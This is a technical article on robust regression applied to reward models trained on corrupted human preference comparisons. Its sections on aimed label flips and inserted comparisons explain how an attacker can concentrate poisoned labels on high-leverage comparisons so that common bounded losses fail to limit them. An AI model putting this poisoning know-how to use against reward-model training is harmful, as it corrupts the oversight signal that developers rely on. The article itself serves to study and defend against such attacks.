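# Robust regression for reward models trained on corrupted preferences: do bounded losses limit high-leverage prompts?

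## Outliers, leverage and how reward models are fitted

Robust regression fits a line, or a more general formula, to data that may be partly wrong, using methods that limit how far a few bad observations can move the result. A reward model is also a formula fitted to data, usually a neural network. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of language models fit it to comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. They then train the language model to produce responses with high reward, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

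Some preference labels are mistakes, and an attacker may have planted others, so researchers have trained reward models with loss functions borrowed from robust regression. How much these losses help depends on a distinction that statisticians first drew when fitting straight lines, between observations with wrong outcomes and observations with unusual input values.

### A line and a distant point

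In a set of five points, four lie exactly on the line $y = x$, at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, and the fifth is at $x = 20$, $y = 0$. A residual is the observed $y$ minus the height of the fitted line at that $x$, and least squares, the standard method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. The line through the four good points has slope 1 and would leave the fifth point with a residual of −20. The least squares line for all five points has slope −0.12, so it slopes the wrong way. The fifth point now has a residual of only −0.32, the smallest of the five in size. The largest, 1.76, is at the good point $x = 4$, so removing the point with the largest residual would remove a good point and keep the bad one.

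The reason is that the residuals of every least squares line, each multiplied by the signed distance of its $x$ from the average $x$, sum to zero. CMU's *Lecture 20* (2015), a set of university course notes on regression, explains that a large residual far from the average is therefore hard for the other points to balance. Instead, the line tilts toward the distant point, which makes that point's residual smaller.

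The same thing happens with real data. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) plots the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their surface temperature. Most of the stars form a band that slopes upward, but four giant stars far off to one side give the least squares line a negative slope. Their residuals are no larger than those of some ordinary stars. The giants were measured correctly but belong to a different population of stars, so an outlier is not necessarily an error.

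Leverage measures how far an observation's explanatory variables (here just $x$) lie from the rest. To put a number on it, write the explanatory variables of $n$ observations as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $p$ columns, one for each coefficient. The fitted values are then $\hat y = Hy$, where

$$H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$$

is the hat matrix. The leverage score of observation $i$ is the diagonal entry $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$: if $y_i$ rises by one unit, the fitted value at that point rises by $h_i$. The outcomes do not enter the formula at all. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, show that the score lies between 0 and 1 and averages $p/n$, and they suggest paying particular attention to any point above $2p/n$. At a score of 1 the fit passes exactly through the point, whatever its outcome. The distant point above has a score of 0.984, against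 an average of 0.4.

We can also use the leverage score $h_i$ to find how far the point is from the good line, even though its residual is small. Dividing a residual by $1 - h_i$ gives the residual the point would have had if the fit had not used it, which here is $-0.32/0.016 = -20$.

With several explanatory variables, a point's distance from the average adds more leverage in directions where the rest of the data vary little. Hoaglin and Welsch illustrate this with ten wooden beams, whose strength they predict from density and moisture. One beam is extreme in neither variable, but its combination of the two is rare, and its leverage score of 0.604 is just above the threshold of 0.6. Its residual is unremarkable, but removing the beam moves each coefficient by about one standard error.

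High-leverage observations can improve a fit or distort it. Rousseeuw and Hubert call such an observation a good leverage point if it follows the pattern of the other data and a bad leverage point if it contradicts that pattern. An observation with ordinary predictor values and a wrong outcome is a vertical outlier. Good leverage points make the fit more accurate because they carry most of the information about the slope, so a method that discards everything unusual is safer but less precise.

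### Influence function and breakdown point

One measure of an estimate's robustness is its influence function, the rate at which the estimate changes when a vanishingly small share of the data moves to a chosen point. For the mean, moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to a point $z$ changes the estimate by $\varepsilon(z - \text{mean})$, so the influence function is $z - \text{mean}$ and grows without limit as $z$ moves away. For the median, the influence function is bounded, because once $z$ is beyond the middle of the data, moving it farther away doesn't change the estimate.

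The breakdown point concerns larger amounts of contamination. It is the smallest share of the data that an adversary would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far or otherwise make it useless. Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate it with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65, and a larger error would move it further. Because replacing one observation in $n$ is enough, the mean's breakdown point is $1/n$, which approaches zero as the sample grows. The median stays at 6.28. Its breakdown point is about 50%, the highest possible, because beyond that most of the data would be bad.

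M-estimators for the centre and spread of multivariate data, which can cap the pull of each observation, were the first such methods with a bounded influence function, according to Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*. But their breakdown point is low, so a proof that one bad observation can do only limited harm does not establish how much harm a coordinated group can do.

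For least squares regression the influence function has a form that matters for everything that follows. Up to a fixed matrix, the influence of an observation is

$$\text{residual} \times \text{explanatory variables}.$$

A vertical outlier can strongly influence a regression fit through its residual, while a bad leverage point does so mainly through its explanatory variables and can still have a small residual.

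### Reward models as logistic regression

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The margin $m$ of a comparison is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$, which makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

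The connection to regression is closest if the features are fixed. Suppose a vector $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response in the context of its prompt (for instance, the activations in the last hidden layer of a network that no longer changes) and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Then the margin is $\theta^\top v$, where

$$v = \phi(x, y_{\text{better}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{worse}})$$

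is the feature difference of the comparison. It takes the place of the explanatory variables. The residual is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, $1 - \sigma(\theta^\top v)$, and each comparison pulls the weights $\theta$ by

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\theta^\top v)\big)\, v.$$

This is the same product as in least squares, but here the residual can never exceed 1 because it is a difference between probabilities. The formula does not cap $v$.

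Leverage is defined the same way for comparisons, with $v$ in place of $x_i$. A high-leverage comparison has a feature difference whose direction or length few other comparisons share. In an extreme case, one comparison out of 10,000 might be the only one whose two responses differ in some feature, such as the presence of a chemical formula. That comparison alone then determines the weight on the feature. Whichever response the label prefers, training can make the label as probable as desired by changing this one weight. The residual therefore shrinks towards zero even when the label is wrong, and shows almost no sign of the error.

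Scaling the features does not remove the problem. If every feature vector has length at most 1, no feature difference is longer than 2, but the comparison with the chemical formula still shares its direction with no other comparison, however short its $v$ is.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is a constant $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the probability the language model gives the response and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. Suppose the language model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalizing term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in each comparison. Then DPO is also logistic regression on $v$, with a known offset for each comparison, as Yang, Xu and Lai set out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization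 under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

In practice the features are not fixed, because training changes the whole network. The pull of a comparison is still a product, but now of the residual and the gradient of the margin with respect to the network's weights. This gradient changes during training, so a comparison that has high leverage at the start may not have it at the end. Theorems about fixed features are therefore a guide to neural reward models, but they are not guaranteed to carry over unchanged.

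### What an unusual prompt can do

Because only reward differences enter the Bradley-Terry formula, anything that depends on the prompt alone drops out. Add any function $c(x)$ to the reward, and the margin becomes

$$r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The probabilities and the loss are the same. Similarly, an entry of $\phi$ that records only a property of the prompt, such as its language or topic, has the same value for both responses, so it contributes zero to $v$.

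An unusual prompt therefore affects the fit only through the difference between its two responses. Take a prompt in a language that occurs nowhere else in the data. If its two responses are nearly identical, their features will normally be close, so $v$ is short and the comparison hardly changes the fit. If the responses differ in a way that only this language makes possible, $v$ may point in a direction that no other comparison does. An everyday prompt can also have high leverage if one of its responses is strange enough, so "high-leverage prompt" is loose shorthand for a high-leverage comparison.

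The cancellation occurs only with comparisons. *Poolwise* (2026), a work on evaluating reward models across prompts, points out that a model fitted to numerical ratings lacks this protection because the ratings also determine the general level of reward for each prompt. An attacker who inflated every rating for one odd prompt would raise that level, which comparison data do not determine.

### Random flips, aimed flips and inserted comparisons

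Corruption of comparison data comes in three kinds, which differ in how much control they give over the product of residual and feature difference.

Random flips are labels that are wrong by chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) includes an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from a noiseless judge's. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. This is less surprising than the percentage suggests, because the logistic loss assumes this kind of disagreement, most of which falls on pairs of nearly equal quality, and because errors in directions that many comparisons share tend to average out. Flips that occur at the same rate in every comparison, even when one response is clearly better, fit the Bradley-Terry model less well.

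Aimed flips are wrong labels concentrated on particular comparisons. An attacker may choose these comparisons, or the errors may come from a bias that annotators share on one type of question. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats such corruption as an arbitrary disturbance to a small fraction of the labels, and describes it as generally harder to handle than random flipping.

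Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct label. A comparison pulls the weights by $(1-p)v$ with that label and by $-pv$ with the flipped one, so the two pulls differ by $v$ whatever the value of $p$. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves the corresponding result for DPO with fixed features, where the constant $\beta$ multiplies $v$, and uses it to construct attacks. Yang and colleagues use it for defence. Because a flip only reverses the sign of $v$, a defender can compute the size of the possible shift for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false. That size is the length of $v$, which is only part of leverage, because how far the fitted weights move also depends on how many other comparisons constrain them in that direction.

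Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparisons have high leverage. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels produces 500 wrong labels, of which about five are on high-leverage comparisons. An attacker who chooses which 500 labels to flip can reverse all 100. An experiment with random flips can therefore contain many wrong labels but almost no bad leverage points.

Inserting comparisons gives an attacker the most freedom, because whoever writes the prompt and both responses chooses $v$ as well as the label, whereas aimed flips are limited to the leverage already in the data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who inspects the dataset and rewrites up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, including both features and labels. One part of their defence alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the comparisons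 that fit worst. They note that this works only if the corruption is confined to the labels, so they first rescale the feature differences by a robust estimate of their spread and filter out suspicious ones. The distant point on the line suggests why this extra step is needed, since a comparison that has already pulled the fit towards itself is not among those that fit worst.

Losses borrowed from robust regression change how a comparison's influence on the fit depends on its residual. Huber's loss caps the residual's contribution, and Tukey's bisquare returns it to zero when the residual is very large. Neither loss limits the feature difference that multiplies this contribution.

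## Theory for linear regression: what a bounded loss and a preliminary scale estimate guarantee

"Bounded" has three meanings in robust regression, and a method can be bounded in one sense but not another. A loss with a bounded slope, such as Huber's, keeps growing with the residual, but never faster than a fixed rate. A bounded loss, such as Tukey's bisquare, stops growing, so a residual of 1,000 adds no more to the total loss than a residual of 10. An estimate has bounded influence if its influence function stays below a fixed limit, whatever the bad observation's explanatory variables and outcome. Neither loss achieves this without a leverage weight, a factor that reduces an observation's effect on the fit when its explanatory variables are unusual.

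### Capping the residual

Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, defined M-estimators for regression, which replace the square in least squares by another function $\rho$ of the residual:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^n \rho\left(\frac{y_i - x_i^\top\beta}{\hat\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the typical size of a residual. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so with $\psi = \rho'$ and $r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\beta$,

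$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi(r_i/\hat\sigma)\, x_i = 0.$$

Each observation pulls on the fit by $\psi$ of its scaled residual times its explanatory variables. For least squares $\psi(u) = u$. Huber's loss is $u^2/2$ up to a threshold $k$ and the straight line $k|u| - k^2/2$ beyond it, so $\psi$ follows the residual up to $k$ and then stays there. The bisquare is

$$\rho(u) = \frac{c^2}{6}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{u^2}{c^2}\right)^3\right], \qquad \psi(u) = u\left(1 - \frac{u^2}{c^2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{for } |u| \le c,$$

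and beyond $c$ the loss is constant at $c^2/6$ and $\psi$ is zero. The pull therefore rises, falls back and vanishes, which is why statisticians call the bisquare redescending.

The usual constants are $k = 1.345$ for Huber's loss and $c = 4.685$ for the bisquare. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, explain that with normal errors and no outliers, both give 95% efficiency, meaning about the precision that least squares would reach with 95% as much data. Smaller constants resist outliers better but are less efficient when there are none. Loh (2015), in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators*, gives the largest value of the bisquare's $\psi$ as $16c/(25\sqrt5)$. For $c = 4.685$ that is 1.341, reached at a residual of about 2.1 scale units, and Huber's cap is 1.345. At their standard settings, the two losses therefore limit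 a residual's pull to almost the same maximum, but they differ in how much pull larger residuals have.

*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) proves that Huber's loss gives the smallest worst-case variance for estimating the centre of a set of numbers when a known share of normal data is replaced by arbitrary symmetric contamination. Leverage does not arise in this problem because there are no explanatory variables.

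### The influence function of an M-estimator

Suppose the errors $\epsilon$ are independent of $x$ and the scale $\sigma$ is known. The true coefficients then solve $E[\psi(r/\sigma)\,x] = 0$. Now move a share $t$ of the data to one point $(x_0, y_0)$. The new solution $\beta_t$ satisfies

$$(1-t)\,E\left[\psi\left(\frac{y - x^\top\beta_t}{\sigma}\right)x\right] + t\,\psi\left(\frac{y_0 - x_0^\top\beta_t}{\sigma}\right)x_0 = 0.$$

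Differentiate with respect to $t$ and set $t = 0$. The expectation itself is zero at the true coefficients, so two terms remain. One is the pull of the new point, $\psi(r_0/\sigma)\,x_0$, where $r_0$ is its residual from the true fit. The other is the resistance of the rest of the data, $E[\psi'(\epsilon/\sigma)]\,E[xx^\top]/\sigma$, multiplied by the rate at which $\beta_t$ changes. The two must balance, which gives

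$$\text{IF}(x_0, y_0) = \frac{\sigma\,\psi(r_0/\sigma)}{E[\psi'(\epsilon/\sigma)]}\,\big(E[xx^\top]\big)^{-1} x_0.$$

For both Huber's loss and the bisquare, the fraction is a bounded function of the residual, so an extreme outcome at an ordinary $x_0$ has limited influence. The factor to the right of the fraction grows in proportion to $x_0$ without limit, whatever the choice of $\psi$. Loh also concludes that these estimators resist outliers in the errors but not in the explanatory variables.

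Influence is unbounded under both losses, but in different ways. Under Huber's loss, a point far away in $x$ has a large influence even if its outcome is extreme, because its pull stays at the cap. The bisquare gives such a point no influence once its residual exceeds $c$. The dangerous points for the bisquare are far away in $x$ but close to the true plane, with residuals of about two scale units.

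### Eleven points through the origin

A small example shows both effects. The data are ten points $(x, x)$ for $x = 1, \dots, 10$ and one bad point at $(100, 0)$. The model is a line through the origin with slope $b$, and the scale is fixed at 1. The correct slope is $b = 1$.

Least squares gives $b = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 385/10{,}385 \approx 0.037$. The bad point has a leverage score of $10{,}000/10{,}385 = 0.963$, and its residual from the fitted line is only −3.7.

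Huber's loss with threshold 1 does worse. Near the solution the nine good points from $x = 2$ to $x = 10$ all have residuals above the threshold, so each pulls by exactly its $x$, for a total of 54. The good point at $x = 1$ adds $1 - b$. The bad point has residual $-100b$, which is below the threshold, so it pulls back by $100 \times 100b$. Balance requires

$$54 + (1 - b) = 10{,}000\,b, \qquad b = \frac{55}{10{,}001} \approx 0.0055.$$

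The cap limits the influence of nine of the ten good points, which count as outliers, but not that of the bad point, whose residual is −0.55. A steeper line would not overcome the bad point's influence, because at the cap that point pulls by 100, while the ten good points together can pull by at most 55.

The bisquare loss with $c = 4.685$ has two local minima. The global minimum is at $b = 1$, where the good points have zero residual and the total loss is the bad point's contribution, the maximum of $c^2/6 \approx 3.66$. The other minimum is at $b \approx 0.0008$, where the bad point contributes almost nothing, six good points each contribute the maximum, and the total is about 30.6. Between the two, the loss peaks at $b \approx 0.043$. A search that goes steadily downhill from any slope between 0 and that peak ends at the wrong minimum, and the least squares and Huber slopes both lie in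 that range.

One minimum of the bisquare loss therefore gives the right answer, but an ordinary search may never find it. Loh proposes a two-step procedure that first fits with Huber's loss, then uses that fit as the starting point for minimizing a bisquare or similar loss, and proves that it converges to a good solution. The proof for the plain version requires explanatory variables with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This condition excludes the point at $x = 100$, and in this example the Huber start leads to the wrong minimum.

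A local solution can be arbitrarily bad. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, studied losses such as the Cauchy loss, $\log(1 + u^2)$, which grows without limit but ever more slowly. They point to examples in which changing a single outcome sends a local solution to infinity, while the global minimum stays stable even when nearly half the outcomes are corrupted.

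### Why the scale comes first

The Huber threshold of 1.345 applies to residuals divided by $\hat\sigma$, which removes their units. Without this division, changing the outcomes from metres to centimetres would make every residual a hundred times larger, and a Huber fit with the same threshold would treat nearly all of them as outliers. Least squares doesn't need this step because changing the units rescales its coefficients but leaves the fit otherwise unchanged.

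The standard deviation of the residuals is a poor choice for $\hat\sigma$ because outliers inflate it. The common alternative is the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745, a divisor that makes it agree with the standard deviation when the errors are normal. The median resists outliers, but the residuals come from a fit, and if that fit is bad, many good observations have large residuals.

In the eleven-point example, the median absolute residual from the least squares line is 4.81, which gives a scale estimate of 7.14. The bad point's residual is only about half of that, so it does not look like an outlier. The inflated scale also changes which line minimizes the loss. With $\hat\sigma = 7.14$, the bisquare's total loss is 3.66 at slope 1 but 3.45 at slope 0.034, so even a perfect search for the global minimum would return the wrong line.

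S-estimators avoid this circle by choosing the fit and its scale together. For every candidate $\beta$ they compute a robust scale $\sigma(\beta)$ from

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho_0\left(\frac{r_i(\beta)}{\sigma(\beta)}\right) = \frac12,$$

where $\rho_0$ is a bounded loss rescaled to have maximum 1. The estimate is the $\beta$ with the smallest $\sigma(\beta)$. With the bisquare, a constant of 1.548 gives a breakdown point of one half, according to the documentation of robustbase, a package for the statistical language R. (In the example, slope 1 fits ten of eleven points exactly, so its S-scale is zero. That is why the example fixes the scale at 1 instead. Real data have noise and hence a positive scale.)

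However, Yu, Yao and Bai (2014) report in their review, *Robust Linear Regression*, that an S-estimate with this constant has an efficiency of only 29%. If the errors were normal, least squares would reach the same precision with less than a third of the data.

Standard practice is to fix the scale first, but one can also estimate the scale and coefficients in a single minimization. Mizera and Müller state that their breakdown result for the Cauchy loss still holds in that case, with minor modifications, provided the estimate is the global minimum.

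### The MM-estimator in three stages

The MM-estimator, from Yohai's (1987) *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, combines an S-estimate's resistance to outliers with an M-estimate's precision in three stages.

1. Compute an initial fit $\hat\beta_0$ with a high breakdown point, usually an S-estimate. It need not be precise.
2. Compute a robust scale $\hat\sigma$ from the residuals of $\hat\beta_0$, using the equation above with the bisquare at constant 1.548. Keep this scale fixed from now on.
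3. Starting from $\hat\beta_0$, minimize $\sum \rho_1(r_i/\hat\sigma)$, where $\rho_1$ is the bisquare with a larger constant, usually 4.685, again rescaled to have maximum 1.

The small constant in the second stage determines the breakdown point, and the larger constant in the third determines the efficiency. For the third stage, Yu and colleagues list constants of 3.14 for 80% efficiency, 3.44 for 85%, 3.88 for 90% and 4.68 for 95%. They recommend 3.44 because Yohai found that larger constants make the estimate more sensitive to outliers, even though its breakdown point stays the same.

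The final fit keeps the breakdown point of the initial fit. A bisquare with a larger constant is never above one with a smaller constant, so $\rho_1 \le \rho_0$ everywhere. The average of $\rho_0$ at the initial fit is exactly one half, so the average of $\rho_1$ there is at most one half. The third stage never increases this average, so it is also at most one half at the final fit. Suppose an attacker who controls fewer than half the observations could push the final coefficients arbitrarily far away. The residuals of the good observations would then grow beyond $4.685\,\hat\sigma$, and each would have the maximum loss of 1. Because these observations are more than half the data, the average loss would exceed one half, which contradicts the bound.

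This argument assumes that the scale $\hat\sigma$ stays bounded, so $\hat\sigma$ has to come from a fit with a high breakdown point. It also assumes that a change in the coefficients alters the prediction for every good observation, but the prediction stays the same for any observation whose $x$ is perpendicular to the change. The highest possible breakdown point is therefore below one half. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006) note that no regression estimate that responds consistently to shifts and changes of units can exceed $(n - p + 1)/2n$, rounded down to a whole number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the limit is 49.95% for 10 coefficients and 29.5% for 4,096, a plausible size for the last hidden layer of a reward model.

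The argument requires the third-stage fit to have no more loss than the starting fit, but the fit need not be the global minimum. Lopuhaä (2023), in *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models*, stresses that solving the equation in $\psi$ alone guarantees nothing about breakdown, since the false solution near zero in the eleven-point example solves it too. The argument also fails for Huber's loss, because a bad observation can then add more loss than all the good ones together, and the fit may move a long way to reduce that loss.

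Fox and Weisberg's example with real data has more moderate outliers. They predict the prestige of 45 occupations from income and education. Two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors, pull the income coefficient down. Least squares gives 0.599 with them and 0.867 without them. On the full data, Huber's loss gives 0.701, which is 38% of the way to 0.867, and the MM-estimator gives 0.783, which is 69% of the way. Both methods give these two occupations some of their lowest weights. When bad observations still have visible residuals, Huber's loss helps, though less than a bounded loss with a good initial estimate.

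### Weights for unusual explanatory variables

The other approach reduces the pull of high-leverage observations directly. Mallows' estimator multiplies each term of the equation by a weight $w_i$ that depends only on $x_i$, and Schweppe's estimator also uses the weight inside $\psi$:

$$\text{Mallows: } \sum_i w_i\,\psi\left(\frac{r_i}{\hat\sigma}\right)x_i = 0, \qquad \text{Schweppe: } \sum_i w_i\,\psi\left(\frac{r_i}{w_i\hat\sigma}\right)x_i = 0.$$

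If the weight $w_i$ shrinks at least as fast as $x_i$ grows, then $w_i x_i$ is bounded. Each observation then has a bounded effect on the estimate, so the influence function is bounded in both $x$ and $y$.

The two estimators treat good leverage points differently. Mallows' weight reduces the influence of a distant observation even if the observation fits well. In Schweppe's form with Huber's $\psi$, the weights cancel for small residuals, and the threshold shrinks from $k$ to $w_i k$. A distant observation therefore keeps its full influence as long as its residual stays within the lower threshold. This preserves some precision, but ordinary noise at a distant point can still exceed that threshold, so Yu and colleagues list a loss of efficiency as a drawback of both estimators. They also cite a proof that Schweppe's estimator is inconsistent when the errors are asymmetric, which means it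 can converge to the wrong coefficients even as the amount of data grows without limit.

With $w = 1/x$ in the eleven-point example and Huber's loss with threshold 1, each observation's pull is at most 1. In Mallows' form, $b$ solves $55(1 - b) = 1$, so $b = 0.982$. In Schweppe's form, the good points keep their full pull and $b$ solves $385(1 - b) = 1$, so $b = 0.997$.

Yu and colleagues give a different weight for Mallows' estimator, $\sqrt{1 - h_i}$, where $h_i$ is the leverage score from the hat matrix. This weight also works for the single bad point, which gets a weight of 0.19 and a pull of at most 19, and the slope is 0.950. But leverage scores depend on all the data, including the bad points. With a second copy of the bad point, each copy has a leverage score of 0.49 and a weight of 0.71. Their combined pull can reach 143, compared with at most 55 for the good points, and the slope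 falls to 0.004.

| Fit, with scale 1 | Slope with one bad point | Slope with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0027 |
| Bisquare, downhill from least squares | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| Mallows, weight $\sqrt{1-h}$ | 0.950 | 0.004 |
| Mallows, weight $1/x$ | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| Schweppe, weight $1/x$ | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Bisquare, global minimum | 1 | 1 |

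The weight $1/x$ is not affected by this because it depends on distance measured in fixed units. With several explanatory variables there is no obvious fixed unit, because distance has to be measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. Statisticians therefore estimate that spread robustly before they compute the weights. Weights on preference data have the same problem.

Even with well-chosen weights, these weighted estimators can tolerate only a limited fraction of bad observations. *Robust Linear Regression* and *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984) both put this limit, the breakdown point, at no more than $1/(p+1)$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. This is partly because the influence of good observations is spread over all $p$ directions, while an attacker can put every bad observation in the same direction.

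The eleven-point example doesn't show this weakness because it has only one coefficient, for which the limit is one half. Mallows' estimator with weight $1/x$ still gives a slope of 0.667 with nine copies of the bad point. With a tenth copy, there are as many bad points as good ones, and the slope drops to 0.01. The limit is 9.1% with 10 coefficients and 0.024% with 4,096, or about two observations in 10,000.

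### Bounded influence against high breakdown

An MM-estimator can tolerate almost half the data being bad, even though its influence function is unbounded in $x$. Mallows and Schweppe estimators have bounded influence functions, but when there are many coefficients, a small minority of bad observations may be enough to make their estimates arbitrarily wrong.

It may seem odd that an estimate with unbounded influence can be so hard to break. Suppose $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the scale is 1, and an attacker moves 1% of the data to a distance $x_0$, each with a residual of 1 from the true line. A residual of this size is in the middle range, where the bisquare is nearly quadratic, so the least squares formula gives a good approximation to the change in slope:

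$$\Delta b \approx \frac{0.01\,x_0}{0.99 + 0.01\,x_0^2}.$$

At $x_0 = 10$ the slope changes by 0.05. At $x_0 = 100$ the influence function predicts a change of about 1, but the actual change is 0.01. The bad points lie only 1 unit above the true line, so at that distance a slope change of 0.01 makes the line pass through them, and they don't tilt it any further. Points with larger residuals could tilt the line more, but the bisquare gives zero weight to residuals beyond 4.685 scale units.

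The unbounded influence still makes the estimate more sensitive to very rare corruption. In this calculation the most harmful distance is about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for a share $\varepsilon$ of bad data, and the worst change is about $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$. An estimate with bounded influence changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For one bad observation in 10,000, $\sqrt\varepsilon/2$ is 0.005, which is 50 times $\varepsilon$. The leverage weights therefore have the better guarantee when corruption is very rare, but the MM-estimator's is better for heavier corruption in many dimensions.

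An estimator can have both properties. One way is to take a single step from a fit with a high breakdown point towards the solution of a weighted equation. In *Bounded Influence Regression Using High Breakdown Scatter Matrices*, Croux, Van Aelst and Dehon (2003) instead computed the regression coefficients from a robust estimate of the joint spread of $x$ and $y$. They compared this method with two one-step estimators and with least trimmed squares, which minimizes the sum of roughly the smallest half of the squared residuals and has a breakdown point of one half.

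Their simulation used 1,000 samples of 100 observations each, with four explanatory variables and true slopes of zero. In one setting, 10% of the observations formed a tight cluster of bad leverage points, with all four explanatory variables and the outcome at about 19.4. The average bias per slope was 0.225 for least trimmed squares, 0.106 for the one-step estimator with Mallows weights, 0.045 for the one with Schweppe weights and 0.003 for their own method.

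The figure of 0.225 is close to 0.25, the average slope of a plane that passes through the origin and the cluster, so the cluster had determined the least trimmed squares fit in most samples, with a fifth of the contamination that the estimator's breakdown point allows. The theorem still holds because the slopes stayed finite. Tilting the plane by 0.25 in each direction only slightly increases the residuals of the good observations, and it lets the plane fit ten observations almost perfectly. Corruption well below the breakdown point may therefore cause errors large enough to matter.

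### Huber's objection to bounded influence

In 1983 Peter Huber criticized bounded-influence regression. He thought a statistician should reduce the influence of an observation's position only when its leverage score exceeds a high cutoff, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Below the cutoff, a leverage weight throws away some of the most informative data to guard against a danger that Huber considered small.

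The argument depends on where errors come from. Krasker and Welsch, whose own estimators were among those criticized in the paper under discussion, replied in *Comment* (1983) that the paper allowed gross errors in the outcomes but assumed that the explanatory variables were free of error. The paper's main thesis was that groups of leverage points should be treated differently from single ones, because gross errors are unlikely to concentrate in one region of the explanatory variables. Krasker and Welsch added that the paper's theory covered only regression through the origin with one coefficient. This last limitation was not fundamental, because another discussant's reply, also titled *Comment* (1983), extended the large-sample results to several explanatory variables.

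Huber's assumption about nature is reasonable for random mistakes but fails for an attacker, who gains the most by concentrating errors. If the eleven-point example has five copies of the bad point, each has a leverage score of 0.198, just below the lowest cutoff Huber suggested, and the least squares slope is 0.008. A rule that flags only very high individual scores would miss all five.

Huber (2002) wrote in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%. Fox and Weisberg caution that estimates with a very high breakdown point can hide the fact that the model is wrong. A large group of observations that contradicts the fit may be corrupt or may follow a real pattern that the model left out.

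### When only the outcomes can be wrong

Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of only $1/n$ when an attacker can choose $x$ as well as $y$, but someone who only flips preference labels cannot choose $x$. Mizera and Müller analysed the corresponding case in linear regression, where $x$ is fixed and $y$ can be corrupted arbitrarily.

For least absolute deviations, which minimizes the sum of $|r_i|$, they show exactly how many corrupted outcomes it takes to break the fit. For a slope through the origin, this is the smallest number of observations whose $|x|$ values sum to at least as much as those of the rest. For $x = 1, \dots, 10$ the number is four, since the three largest values sum to $10 + 9 + 8 = 27$, which is less than the remaining 28, so three arbitrary outcomes cannot break the fit. For Huber's loss, the number differs by at most one.

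This also explains why Yu and colleagues give the breakdown point of least absolute deviations as $1/n$, while Fox and Weisberg give it as about 29%. The $1/n$ figure applies when $x$ can be corrupted. The counting rule gives about 29% when $x$ stays fixed at many evenly spaced values, starting at zero.

If the data also include the observation at $x = 100$, it outweighs all the others together, so corrupting its outcome alone is enough to break the estimate, even though the attacker did not change $x$. Keeping the explanatory variables fixed therefore protects a bounded-slope loss only if no small group of observations has most of the leverage.

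With the Cauchy loss, six of these eleven outcomes must be corrupted to break the fit, wherever the $x$ values lie, provided that the estimate is the global minimum and the scale is fixed. The loss grows so slowly that fitting one distant observation badly still adds less to the total loss than fitting the other ten badly.

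## Theory for binary comparisons: which limits carry over

In linear regression a corrupted outcome can be any number, but a comparison has only two possible labels. A wrong label by itself can therefore do only limited damage, and the feature difference matters more. Two tools from linear regression are also unnecessary, because the usual loss for comparisons already has a bounded slope and there is no residual scale to estimate.

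### A cap that ordinary training already has

The logistic loss of a comparison with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The absolute value of its slope is the residual, $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is never above 1. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is this residual times the feature difference $v$.

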